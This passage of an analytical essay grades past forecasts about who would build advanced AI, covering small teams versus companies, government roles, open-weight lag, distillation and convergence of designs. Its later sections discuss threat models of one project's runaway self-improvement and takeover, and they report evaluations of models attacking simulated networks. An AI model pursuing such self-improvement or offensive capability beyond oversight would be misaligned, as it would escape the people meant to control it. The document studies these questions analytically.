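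That October, in *what would it take to move rapidly* (2010), he expected to have enough money for a handful of full-time people. About 40% of the design existed as software. Although the project had free software and volunteers, the team had mostly chosen which parts to write based on what Novamente's customers could use rather than what general AI needed most.

A government could also build advanced AI, as the United States had built the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project. Bostrom discussed this in *Superintelligence* and expected that a state would probably try to nationalise a project on its territory if it believed the project was close to a takeoff. He was less sure how large the successful project would be. He thought building AI might take a very large research programme, but that a small group might supply the last critical idea, and he did not rule out a lone programmer.

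Yudkowsky was not very worried about governments developing AI. In 2011 he said that, as far as he could tell, nothing happens when they try. He said officials want a progress report within two years, while the problem needed a few bright people with freedom to explore. He did not think it could be solved by throwing "warm bodies" or "warm computers" at it. Hanson agreed that governments often try to seize a technology too early. He thought secrecy made sense in a total war, for a technology with an immediate military use, but that a country usually gains more by sharing.

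Few of these forecasters favored large companies, although the Oxford poll of 2011 had rated industry about as likely as universities and governments to build advanced AI. A reader of LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky started in 2009, argued for Google in the forum's early years. The reader said that Google would have to decide to build general AI, assemble a team and succeed, but that it could choose from the most talented programmers in the world. The reader thought Google's overall chances might be better than the Institute's.

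In 2009, Legg had the impression that the Institute trusted only one centrally coordinated effort to produce a provably correct design. He compared this to betting on one horse, "and a highly constrained horse at that", and expected it to fail. He suggested that the Institute instead become a parent organisation, similar to a venture capital firm, that would back several promising teams, drop those that made no progress and pick up new ones. Safety research would continue in the background. Once a team made serious progress, the priority would become making its design as safe as possible.

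### The companies that built it

Legg soon started a team himself, co-founding DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Legg and Hassabis both spoke at the 2010 Singularity Summit, where they met Thiel, whose investment fund became one of DeepMind's first backers. The Institute may therefore have done more to bring about advanced AI by holding this conference than by planning to write a seed AI.

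DeepMind showed its first Atari-playing network in December 2013, and Google bought the company the following month for a reported £400 million. Research then became far more expensive. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it.

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit with nine researchers and engineers and pledges of $1 billion from Elon Musk, Thiel and others. It received only about $130 million in donations. In 2019 its leaders set up a profit-making arm because they expected to need billions of dollars for computing, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. Microsoft also built OpenAI a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics processors. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. By 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion.

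A group of OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led its first investment round of $124 million. Ten years earlier, according to Timelines, he and another donor had offered to match gifts to the Singularity Institute up to $125,000. Tallinn supported both organisations because he worried about dangerous AI, but Anthropic needed roughly a thousand times as much money for its first round. Amazon and Google later invested billions.

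In China, some of the builders were already large companies. Alibaba, an online retailer and cloud company, announced in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan, or about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Others were young companies with rich backers. Moonshot AI, founded in 2023, raised about $1 billion within a year, largely from Alibaba. DeepSeek, founded the same year, belonged to the owner of a hedge fund that had already bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips.

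Something like Legg's idea of a parent that backs several teams came about. By 2026 Google owned DeepMind and part of Anthropic, while Microsoft had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Bostrom had suggested in 2014 that AI companies might hold shares in one another to encourage cooperation. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, objected that Bostrom hadn't explained how anyone would bring this about in a competitive market. The cost of computing later helped to do so, because AI companies needed data centres and the firms that owned them wanted large customers.

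Legg's warning against betting on one team proved right, at least for the Institute. The rest of his proposal was advice rather than a forecast, and nobody followed the part about safety. Investors owned stakes in several AI companies, but no parent organisation had the authority to change a team's priorities once that team succeeded.

### Industry's share and spending

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counted 95 notable AI models released in 2025, using a list kept by Epoch AI. Companies made 87 of them, or 92%. Companies and universities made five together, and a university made one without a company.

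| Organisation | Notable models, 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19 |
| Google | 12 |
| Alibaba | 11 |
| Anthropic | 7 |
| xAI | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 4 |

Epoch AI selects the models by hand, and "notable" is a looser standard than "leading", since a model can qualify through historical significance or citations. Industry's share would probably be even larger on a stricter list, because the strongest models cost the most to train.

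In February 2026 Alphabet planned $175 billion to $185 billion of capital spending for the year, mostly on servers and data centres. Amazon planned about $200 billion and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion, which brings the three to roughly $500 billion. These totals include some warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. Even so, Alphabet's plan alone came to about

$180 billion / 8,760 hours ≈ $20 million an hour,

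so several million dollars, the Institute's estimate for a year of building Friendly AI, would have lasted perhaps a quarter of an hour.

Staff numbers grew less dramatically than budgets. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in early 2026, including salespeople, lawyers and others who did no research. That is small for a company of its value, so predictions of a small workforce were less wrong than predictions of a small budget.

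Open-source development followed a similar pattern. Its best test was EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who met online in 2020 and set out to reproduce GPT-3. In February 2022 they released a model with 20 billion weights, about a ninth as many as GPT-3. They had plenty of skill, but could train the model only because a cloud company gave them access to its processors. Many companies now publish open-weight models, but they train them privately. According to Stanford HAI, developers released open-source training code for only 4 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and released no training code at all for 80.

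Goertzel's forecast that an open-source project would build advanced AI therefore failed. Open source did succeed in the tools around the models, such as PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks. This fits Yudkowsky's 2001 argument rather well, because a programmer can improve a library like PyTorch without knowing how to build a mind.

Yudkowsky had hoped to keep insights private, but it was companies with thousands of employees that made secrecy normal, after years in which much of the important work had been published. OpenAI, for instance, built its language models on a transformer design that Google had published. A small team could have relied on other people's published work for a while, but it would still have needed the computers.

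### What governments did instead

No major government built a leading model. The nearest attempt may have been Falcon, which was briefly among the best open-weight models in 2023 and came from a research institute funded by the government of Abu Dhabi. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach general AI, but Congress didn't create one. A year later President Trump launched the Genesis Mission and compared it to the Manhattan Project, but it aimed to apply AI to science, using national laboratories and with AI companies as partners.

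Cost was a major reason governments led in the 1940s. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion at today's prices. Alphabet planned to spend about five times that inflation-adjusted amount in 2026 alone, so companies did not have to wait for government funding.

Governments mostly acted as customers and regulators. In July 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Their combined maximum of $800 million is less than 0.5% of Alphabet's capital budget for 2026.

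Buying AI also led to a dispute over who decides how to use it. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused, and in 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A state that had built its own model would not have had this dispute. The designation fell well short of nationalising the company, but it showed that a government might use its power against a developer before any takeoff.

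Since October 2022 the United States has also restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, though it has tightened and loosened the rules several times. Hanson had imagined a state keeping a military technology to itself, but American officials tried to keep only the hardware, while researchers continued to publish many of the ideas. Restricting chips makes sense if they are the scarce ingredient in advanced AI, but it would do little to stop a few people who needed only an insight and an ordinary computer.

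China's government steered its companies more directly, though the companies still developed the models. A 2017 national plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and officials gave particular companies responsibility for areas such as self-driving cars and medical imaging. Since 2023, companies have had to submit public chatbots for a security assessment. In 2025, officials discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia chips, to help Chinese chipmakers.

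The forecast that governments would build advanced AI was wrong for the systems of 2026. Bostrom's more specific claim is not yet decided, because he expected nationalisation only when a state believed that a takeoff was near. Yudkowsky was right that governments would not build advanced AI, but his reason was poor, because using large amounts of computing power worked quite well. Companies did this sooner than governments.

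### Was the forecast half right?

A defender of the small-team forecast can point out that DeepMind had three founders and OpenAI had fewer than a dozen. Many of the important ideas also came from tiny groups with modest equipment. Three people built the ImageNet winner of 2012. Eight people wrote the transformer paper, and they trained their largest model in three and a half days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. Four people wrote OpenAI's first GPT paper in 2018, after training their model for a month on eight graphics processors.

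This is good evidence for the first step of Yudkowsky's scenario, but it does little to distinguish his forecast from those of his rivals. Nearly every company begins with a few people, and Google had two founders. Someone who expected large industry to build advanced AI would also have expected small groups to have many of the ideas. The two views differ on what happens after the insight, especially on how much money the group needs before its system works.

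| Company | Resources before its first major system | System |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | About $50 million, reportedly | Atari player, 2013 |
| OpenAI | About $130 million in donations and $1 billion from Microsoft | GPT-3, 2020 |
| Anthropic | At least $700 million | Claude, 2023 |
| DeepSeek | A hedge fund's backing and about 10,000 chips | DeepSeek-V3, 2024 |

The amounts are upper limits on what each system needed, since no company had spent everything it had raised. DeepMind comes closest to the forecast, but a network that plays Atari games is far from general AI. The companies that built widely useful systems first needed hundreds of millions of dollars or a rich owner. None of their models could take over the remaining work and make further investment unnecessary, and the founders went back to investors for larger sums.

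The small-team forecast failed for the systems of 2026. To apply the surprise test, suppose a follower of Yudkowsky had given a 15% chance that large companies, or start-ups with comparable money, would build the first widely useful general systems, and a believer in industry had given 60%. The outcome would favour the believer in industry by 4 to 1, or 2 bits.

Critics disagree about how much to hold this against Yudkowsky. In 2001 he expected that his own team could build transformative AI, probably around 2008 or 2010, and Garfinkel counted this as a clear failure. Yudkowsky was 21 then and has since disavowed his work from before 2003. Garfinkel also admitted to picking unflattering examples. But the basement scenario dates from 2011, so youth doesn't excuse it. Garfinkel listed it among the more disputable cases, saying that it had not yet proved wrong but that Yudkowsky had been too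 confident in it. He suspected that Yudkowsky had thought of AI as traditional programming, in which people improve a system by writing better code rather than by training it.

Christiano's tone was harsher. He wrote that AI projects had become billion-dollar efforts and that nine people taking over the world with AI looked "even more improbable and crazy" than it had during the debate. He considered that an entirely different question from the one people were now discussing, which was whether a $10 trillion company could grow explosively to $300 trillion.

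Readers then argued over what Christiano had claimed. In one sentence, he had mentioned both Yudkowsky's incorrect prediction about the Higgs boson and his expectation that real AI would come from a small group. One writer took this to mean that Christiano considered both failed predictions. Another reader pointed out that the word "incorrectly" applied only to the Higgs boson prediction. The writer agreed to change the summary, but still thought Christiano had offered the small-group view as evidence against Yudkowsky's judgment.

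The correction was right that Yudkowsky was describing the first AI able to redesign itself and far surpass people. No such AI exists yet, so his claim is still undecided. Christiano argues that it has become less plausible, and he is right, because each generation of leading systems has so far needed more capital than the last.

### Could a cheaper method still come from a small team?

Some capable people still expect a small team to build advanced AI. John Carmack, the programmer behind the video game *Doom*, said in 2022 that one person could write the code for general AI. He raised $20 million for a company to attempt it, and Richard Sutton joined him the next year. Others compare the first transformative AI to a hit game from a tiny studio, which succeeds through a new idea rather than a big budget.

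DeepSeek is the case people most often cite. It had fewer than 200 or so employees when it released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, and the model competed with some of the best American ones. DeepSeek reported that the training run took 2.788 million processor-hours, which at $2 an hour comes to

2.788 million × $2 ≈ $5.6 million.

That is close to what the Singularity Institute thought a year of its project might cost. But the figure covers only the rental value of the chips. Buying the 2,048 chips used in the run would cost about $60 million at $30,000 each. DeepSeek said in its own report that the figure also left out earlier research and experiments, and a team that doesn't already know what works has to pay for those too, including the ones that fail. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, mostly on experiments and other work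 rather than the final training runs of released models.

Falling costs will certainly let small teams build today's systems eventually. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a training run that costs $1 billion now would cost

$1 billion / 3⁶ ≈ $1.4 million

in six years, even if chips became no cheaper. By then, though, large companies would be using the same methods with far more hardware. To build advanced AI first, a small team would need a method that the large companies lacked, or one that gained little from extra computation.

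Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, which hired a few dozen people to look for new ideas and had no product to sell. It resembles the Institute's old plan in almost everything but its budget. Investors had put about $3 billion into this bet by the spring of 2025.

AI agents could make a small staff more powerful, because a few researchers can now direct thousands of them. But agents need computers to run on, so a team that uses them instead of employees still needs capital. A small group may still find the decisive idea, as small groups have before. For the forecast to come true in its original form, the idea would also have to work on hardware the group could afford, and the group would have to keep it from richer competitors until the program could improve itself.

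## One winner or many: the forecasts about competing developers

An AI project can win outright only if its rivals can't use its discoveries before it gets far ahead. Yudkowsky expected this to happen even without much secrecy, because AI designs would differ too much for one project to make much use of what another had learned. Hanson expected designs to become alike, so that discoveries would spread and many organisations would advance together. This disagreement was behind much of their argument about local takeoff, in which one project's ability grows so fast that it leaves all the others behind.

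### Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting one winner

In a December 2008 post from his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky wrote that the systems people proposed at the general AI conferences he had attended had so little in common that he could hardly imagine moving knowledge directly from one to another. He gave the example of two AIs that each see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further knowledge on it, so "their thoughts are effectively written in a different language". Two AIs running the same program could at least start on a common language by looking at the same apple, but AIs with different designs would need an immense amount of work just to agree on how to state facts.

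He thought it would usually be easier to give a new AI raw examples and let it learn everything again. Developers in 2008 did this. They could get a database of chess games, but nobody sold the learned contents of one program for use in another.

Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to improvements in the programs themselves. An AI that found a better way to organise its memory could rewrite its own memory, but a rival with a different design could make little use of the change. He allowed that broad insights would spread more easily. However, he argued that only a few algorithms had come into general use, and that any AI able to understand and install a new one could already do AI research, in which case the takeoff would have begun. He concluded that improvements would stay with the project that made them, as would the further improvements they led to.

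Yudkowsky made an exception for AIs that the same programmers had designed to exchange knowledge. He also warned that humans would still fall behind even if AIs exchanged knowledge freely, because nobody can install an upgrade in a human brain.

### Hanson's reasons for expecting many

Three days later, Hanson answered that Yudkowsky had mistaken an early stage for a permanent one. He argued that new technologies nearly always start in many incompatible forms, such as steam-powered cars. Once some versions work, people learn which are better and settle on the popular ones, which later look like the obvious design. Makers then compete over smaller differences. Hanson wrote that "visionaries" naturally take incompatible approaches, but that commercial developers try much harder to match standards. He thought loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that can build on one another's work.

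A few weeks earlier, Hanson had listed the factors that decide how far the best firm gets ahead when several compete to make, say, the next lawnmower. The leader's margin grows when resources are unequal, when the product's quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when an advantage makes the next win easier. It shrinks when information leaks, and shared standards help rivals use what leaks. He pointed out that our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, while farming and industry produced much less lopsided results. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily by then.

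Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list and added several of his own. He was especially interested in how quickly a competitor can use what it produces in its own next effort. A better AI, unlike a better lawnmower, may help design its successors.

### Why the speed of a takeoff matters

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that the number of winners depends mostly on the speed of the takeoff. If it lasts hours or days, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second one starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time and be able to copy each other. A takeoff of months or years could produce one winner or several.

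Some arithmetic makes the point clearer. Suppose two projects follow the same path, one of them L months behind, and that ability on some scale doubles every d months. The leader is then ahead by a factor of 2^(L/d). With a lead of six months, this gives:

| Ability doubles every | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| Year | 2^0.5 ≈ 1.4 times |
| Month | 2^6 = 64 times |
| Week | 2^26 ≈ 67 million times |

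A rival six months behind is therefore a serious competitor in a slow takeoff and hardly matters in a very fast one.

In 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a mathematical model of an AI race in which competing teams can give up safety for speed. They took the number of teams as given, so their model contains no forecast of how many there would be.

### How many developers were near the front

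In December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sold the most capable models. The best measurements that cover more developers are from late May 2026. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best models from seven developers had the following scores.

| Developer | Model | Score | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
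| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 155.8–167.5 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 154.4–164.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 153.1–164.1 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 151.5–163.7 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max (preview) | 150.2 | 147.0–159.1 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 | 147.6–157.1 |

OpenAI's score rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 158.2 for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, or about one point a month. At that pace, the first four companies were within roughly four months of each other, and all seven were within roughly nine. The ranges overlap so much that even the order of the first four is uncertain.

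The order also changed during the year. In *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, ranked Anthropic first on its index, with 65 points. Meta's newer Muse Wonder scored only 44, so Meta no longer looked close to the front.

The count is three on a strict definition and about eight (the eighth being DeepSeek) if we include every developer that was within a year of the leader at some point in 2026. The newsletter Interconnects counted four substantial providers of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service, and described the open-weight field as far more crowded. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had already noted in November 2025 that a growing number of Chinese companies were reaching the open-weight frontier.

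### How far behind the open-weight models were

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the gap between the best open and closed models shows how long the leading developers keep an ability to themselves. Several groups have measured this gap. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covered a stronger Chinese model released in June. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated lags from the Artificial Analysis index. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks, including eight private ones whose questions developers could not see. Barry estimated the lag on cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Britain's AI Security Institute also estimated it, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the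 frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

| Source | What it compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 on its release, June 2026 | 3.4 |
| Epoch AI | Best open models, January to May 2026 | 4 (average) |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 8 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |
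| Semafor | Cyber tasks, August 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | Cyber tasks, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

The estimates range from about three months to ten, partly because the methods differ. One difference is when they measure the lag. GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on the day it came out, when an open model's lag is smallest. If no better open model appeared for another three months, the lag would grow to 6.4 months and average 4.9 over that period. Epoch AI uses a daily average, but it treats the open model as having caught up whenever the difference in scores could be chance. Without that allowance, its estimate rises from four months to six.

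The choice of test matters more. CAISI gave models a private task, rewriting a program in a different programming language. GLM-5.2 passed 41.7% of the hidden checks and GPT-5.5 passed 78.0%. On a well-known public test of fixing software bugs, they scored 75.3% and 81.0%. Converted to odds, GPT-5.5's advantage was

(0.780 / 0.220) / (0.417 / 0.583) ≈ 5.0

on the private test and only

(0.810 / 0.190) / (0.753 / 0.247) ≈ 1.4

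on the public one. Developers of open models may tune them more heavily to the public tests. The two tasks also differ in other ways, so secrecy may not explain the whole difference, but the results for all 17 benchmarks point in the same direction.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, looked level with the leading models on one measure and well behind them on another. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it beat the best American models in one ranking for front-end coding, the programming of what users see. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it significantly below them at cyber tasks. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The American models also took full control of the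 target program in an average of 20 of 41 tests, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

The gap between open and closed models shows no clear trend. The research firm SemiAnalysis compared the two in successive periods using a combined score. Meta's open Llama 2 scored 39.9 against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, but in December 2024 the open DeepSeek-V3 scored 94.1 against 95.5 for GPT-4o. Closed models that reasoned at length then moved ahead again. UK AISI found that the gap in cyber capabilities had narrowed from as much as ten months through most of 2025, though the best model in its tests had always been a closed one. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

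### How methods and abilities spread

Hanson was right that designs would converge. Most leading models are transformers trained in broadly similar ways, so a change that helps one usually helps another. In 2024, for example, DeepSeek published a way to compress what a transformer stores about earlier tokens, so that long texts use much less memory. Moonshot used the method in Kimi K2 the following year. In 2008 Yudkowsky had expected such a change to stay inside the system it was made for.

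Competitors can also work out a method that nobody has published, because once they know something is possible, they know where to put their effort. OpenAI showed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and kept the details secret, but DeepSeek released a comparable open-weight model, R1, four months later. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes an older case, in which a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

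People take methods with them when they change jobs. Some OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic, and other researchers have left large companies for smaller ones such as Mistral. But researchers also move the other way, and the leading companies pay more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs.

When a developer releases a model's weights, other companies can run the model, study it or train it further without paying for the original training run. But the supply of open models depends on decisions that developers often reverse. Meta's founder argued for open models in 2024, though the company later moved towards closed ones. The Chinese company Baidu moved from closed models towards open ones after DeepSeek's success.

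Distillation works even when the weights are secret. A developer sends a rival's model a large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. DeepSeek did this openly with its own R1, which it used to train smaller models made by Alibaba. On a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, the largest of these students 72.6% and the smallest 28.9%, so a student that is too small loses much of the ability. It doesn't take much text either. Epoch AI puts the amount needed to distil R1 at about 4 billion tokens, while DeepSeek had trained the model underneath it on 14.8 trillion:

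4 billion / 14.8 trillion ≈ 0.03%.

Anthropic has accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission, and MiniMax may have collected around 100 billion tokens. The House Homeland Security Committee (November 2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committee was arguing for action against such copying, and its conclusion is stronger than Epoch AI's estimate that distillation might let a follower do several times as much with the same computing power. A follower usually still has to do a lot of its own trial-and-error training to get a model that reasons well on many kinds of task.

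None of these channels makes the competitors equal. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A company that learns of a new method the day it is released may still need a three-month training run to use it, and by then the leader has moved on. The leaders can also copy the followers, especially when the followers publish their weights. Epoch AI therefore expects computing power to matter more than copying in deciding who competes at the frontier. This fits Hanson's list of factors, in which leaks narrow the gap between competitors and unequal resources widen it.

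Hanson's forecast that designs would converge and improvements would spread held up, while Yudkowsky's forecast that improvements would stay local failed for the systems of 2026. If a follower of Hanson had given this much convergence an 80% chance and a follower of Yudkowsky 20%, the outcome would favour Hanson by 4 to 1, or 2 bits. Yudkowsky had reasoned from the field as it stood and challenged anyone who expected it to change to explain why, which Hanson did within the week.

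### What separate networks still can't pool

Yudkowsky's supporters can object that methods and answers have spread but the learned contents of networks mostly haven't. If one language model was trained on texts about a subject and another wasn't, developers can't simply add the first model's knowledge to the second. They usually train a new model on both sets of texts, and they often start a new generation from random weights, which discards much of what the old weights contained.

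The obvious shortcut is to average the weights of two networks. This fails for a reason much like the one in the apple example. Imagine a tiny network for sorting photographs that has two internal units. After training, its unit 1 responds to fur and its unit 2 to wheels. A second network, trained from different random weights, has learned the same two things in the opposite order. Both work well. But if someone averages them, each unit responds half to fur and half to wheels, and the result can't tell a dog from a car. A layer of 1,000 units has

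1,000! ≈ 4 × 10²⁵⁶⁷

possible orders that all work equally well, so two separately trained networks will practically never match by chance. Researchers have written programs that search for a matching order before averaging, with some success on small image networks.

Averaging does work for networks with a common ancestor. In 2022 Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues took one pretrained image model, gave copies of it further training with different settings and averaged the results. The average was often more accurate than the best single copy. Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues went further that year and combined different skills. If W₀ stands for the original weights and W₁ and W₂ for two copies with extra training, the merged model is

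W = W₀ + λ[(W₁ − W₀) + (W₂ − W₀)],

where λ is a number that sets how strongly to apply the changes. The merged model has much of both skills, because the copies start with their units in the same order and further training seldom rearranges them. Yudkowsky had allowed for something like this when he made an exception for AIs of the same design.

Engineers can also connect networks that don't share an ancestor. They often attach a separately trained image network to a language model by training a small adapter between them. The adapter turns the image network's output into lists of numbers that the language model can process like words. This transfers learned content between different designs with far less work than Yudkowsky expected.

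His claim about content partly held up. Separately trained language models still can't easily exchange knowledge directly, and developers mostly repeat the learning, as he predicted. But he expected this difficulty to help keep gains inside one project, and it hasn't. He assumed two AIs would first need a special language for sharing knowledge, but language models can already use human languages, and one can learn from another's English answers however differently the two store what they know.

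### Whether AI research will let one project pull ahead

Several developers have stayed within months of one another on the way to advanced AI. The number of competitors is weak evidence against Yudkowsky, who had also imagined many projects before a takeoff. Their convergence and copying are stronger evidence against him. Progress up to 2025 also looked a lot like a scenario he described in 2008 as possible but unlikely, in which programmers with only partial insight push an AI smoothly up to average human ability, perhaps on huge amounts of hardware. He said this would count against him to some degree.

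He was more confident that, if progress stayed smooth, programmers could not keep improving such an AI past the smartest humans without it coming to understand its own workings and rapidly improving itself. That prediction is still open because it depends on what happens when AI does most AI research.

Yudkowsky explained the danger with a number from nuclear physics, k. In a reactor, k is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. For AI, it can stand for the number of further improvements that a system finds for itself after each improvement by its human researchers. If all improvements are the same size and k is below 1, one human discovery leads in the end to a total of

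1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

improvements. At k = 0.5 the total is 2, at 0.8 it is 5 and at 0.9 it is 10. At 1 or more there is no limit, until the system runs out of things to improve. Two companies whose systems differ only slightly, with k at 0.8 and 0.9, would therefore progress at very different rates, so a small lead could become a large one shortly before any takeoff. Hanson would reply that k isn't a property of one company's system, because each project depends on chips, tools and ideas from many others.

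In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that the leaders' use of AI in their own research was perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years. Forecasters have since moved their dates earlier. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, a small research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company. If they are right, the test of Yudkowsky's forecast could begin within about a year, but the arrival date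 doesn't show how many companies will have such AI.

The leaders' advantage could be larger than it looks, because companies hold back some models. Epoch AI warns that its estimate leaves out the most capable closed models when their developers don't release them. In the summer of 2026 CAISI tested models on general sale alongside Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations.

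| Model | Rewriting programs | Exploiting software flaws | Security puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 80.1% | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.0% | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60.7% | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7% | 21.4% | 39.3% |

Mythos Preview was far ahead of Opus 4.8, the best Anthropic model in this comparison that was then on general sale, and further ahead of the open-weight GLM-5.2. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was also on general sale, nearly equalled Mythos Preview at rewriting programs and beat it on the security puzzles. These results suggest that when developers hold back models, comparing only public models understates the leaders' advantage over open-weight developers more than it understates the gap between the leaders. OpenAI may also have had a stronger private model.

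Keeping a model private also stops distillation, since outsiders can't train on answers they never see. A company that used its best AI only for its own research would therefore deny followers the method that has helped them most. It could run more AI researchers than rivals with fewer chips, and those researchers wouldn't spread ideas by attending conferences or taking jobs with competitors. Improvements might then stay local because of secrecy, rather than because designs were incompatible.

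There are also reasons to expect competing developers to stay close in capability. Research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments already take up most of the computing power that AI developers buy. A thousand AI researchers waiting for the same chips would not work a thousand times faster than one. The companies in second and third place would probably have their own AI researchers within months, and human employees could still leave with the most important ideas.

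Bostrom argued that the outcome depends mainly on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the gap between developers. If the leading companies are about four months apart, the first would complete a takeoff of a few weeks before the others began theirs, while a takeoff of several years would include them all. Nobody has observed a takeoff, so the single-winner forecast, Hanson's forecast of shared growth and Bostrom's conditional forecast all remain undecided. Existing measurements of the lag can't settle the question, because they mostly compare released models, and the lead that matters is between the models companies use internally.

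## Which ways of reasoning did best, and why

The forecasters drew on very different evidence, from graphs of computer speed to experiments on ferrets. The table below groups their main forecasts by question and gives the main reason for each, so that we can compare methods as well as people.

| Question | Forecast | Main ground | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of knowledge | Lenat: people enter common sense by hand first | Theory of mind | Failed |
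| | Hanson: AI projects import Cyc's facts | Lenat's theory | Failed |
| | Hutter and Mahoney: predicting text requires knowledge | Theory of prediction | Held up |
| | Hanson: AI needs a vast stock of human content | Economics | Held up |
| Number of parts | Minsky, Goertzel: many designed modules | Theory of mind | Failed |
| | AGI-09 respondents: a combination of methods | Poll | Failed |
| | Cannell: one general learner | Brain research | Held up |
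| | Legg: layered networks, with learning from reward | Brain research | Held up |
| Driver of progress | Hanson: more computing power | History of AI | Held up |
| | Yudkowsky: a good design needs little hardware | Brains and evolution | Failed |
| | Legg: computing power stops being the obstacle | Hardware trend | Failed |
| | Yudkowsky: about ten deep insights | Theory of mind | Partly held up |
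| | Hanson: many small improvements | Economics | Partly held up |
| The first three together | Hanson: brain emulation comes first | Trends, software analogy | Failed |
| | Kurzweil: programs translated from brain scans | Trends | Failed |
| Builders | Yudkowsky: a small team | Theory of mind | Failed |
| | Goertzel: an open-source project | Analogy with other software | Failed |
| | Oxford respondents: industry, universities and states equally likely | Poll | Partly held up |
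| Number of competitors | Hanson: designs converge and improvements spread | Economics | Held up |
| | Yudkowsky: improvements stay in one project | State of the field | Failed |
| | Yudkowsky: AIs can't easily share what they learn | State of the field | Partly held up |
| | One winner, or growth shared by many | Various | Not yet decided |

Half of the 22 forecasts failed, but many of the 22 contradicted one another, so some had to fail. The table also understates Yudkowsky's record, because it lists what people expected and leaves out what they rejected. He correctly rejected both Cyc and the idea that emulation would come first.

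### Trends, economics and analogies

Extrapolating a measured trend worked well for predicting the quantity measured. Legg's ten-year forecast for the fastest supercomputer was off by a factor of only 2.3. But he concluded that computing power would no longer hold AI back. That conclusion also depended on how much computation an AI would need, which his graph didn't show. He relied on his own judgment for that and got it wrong.

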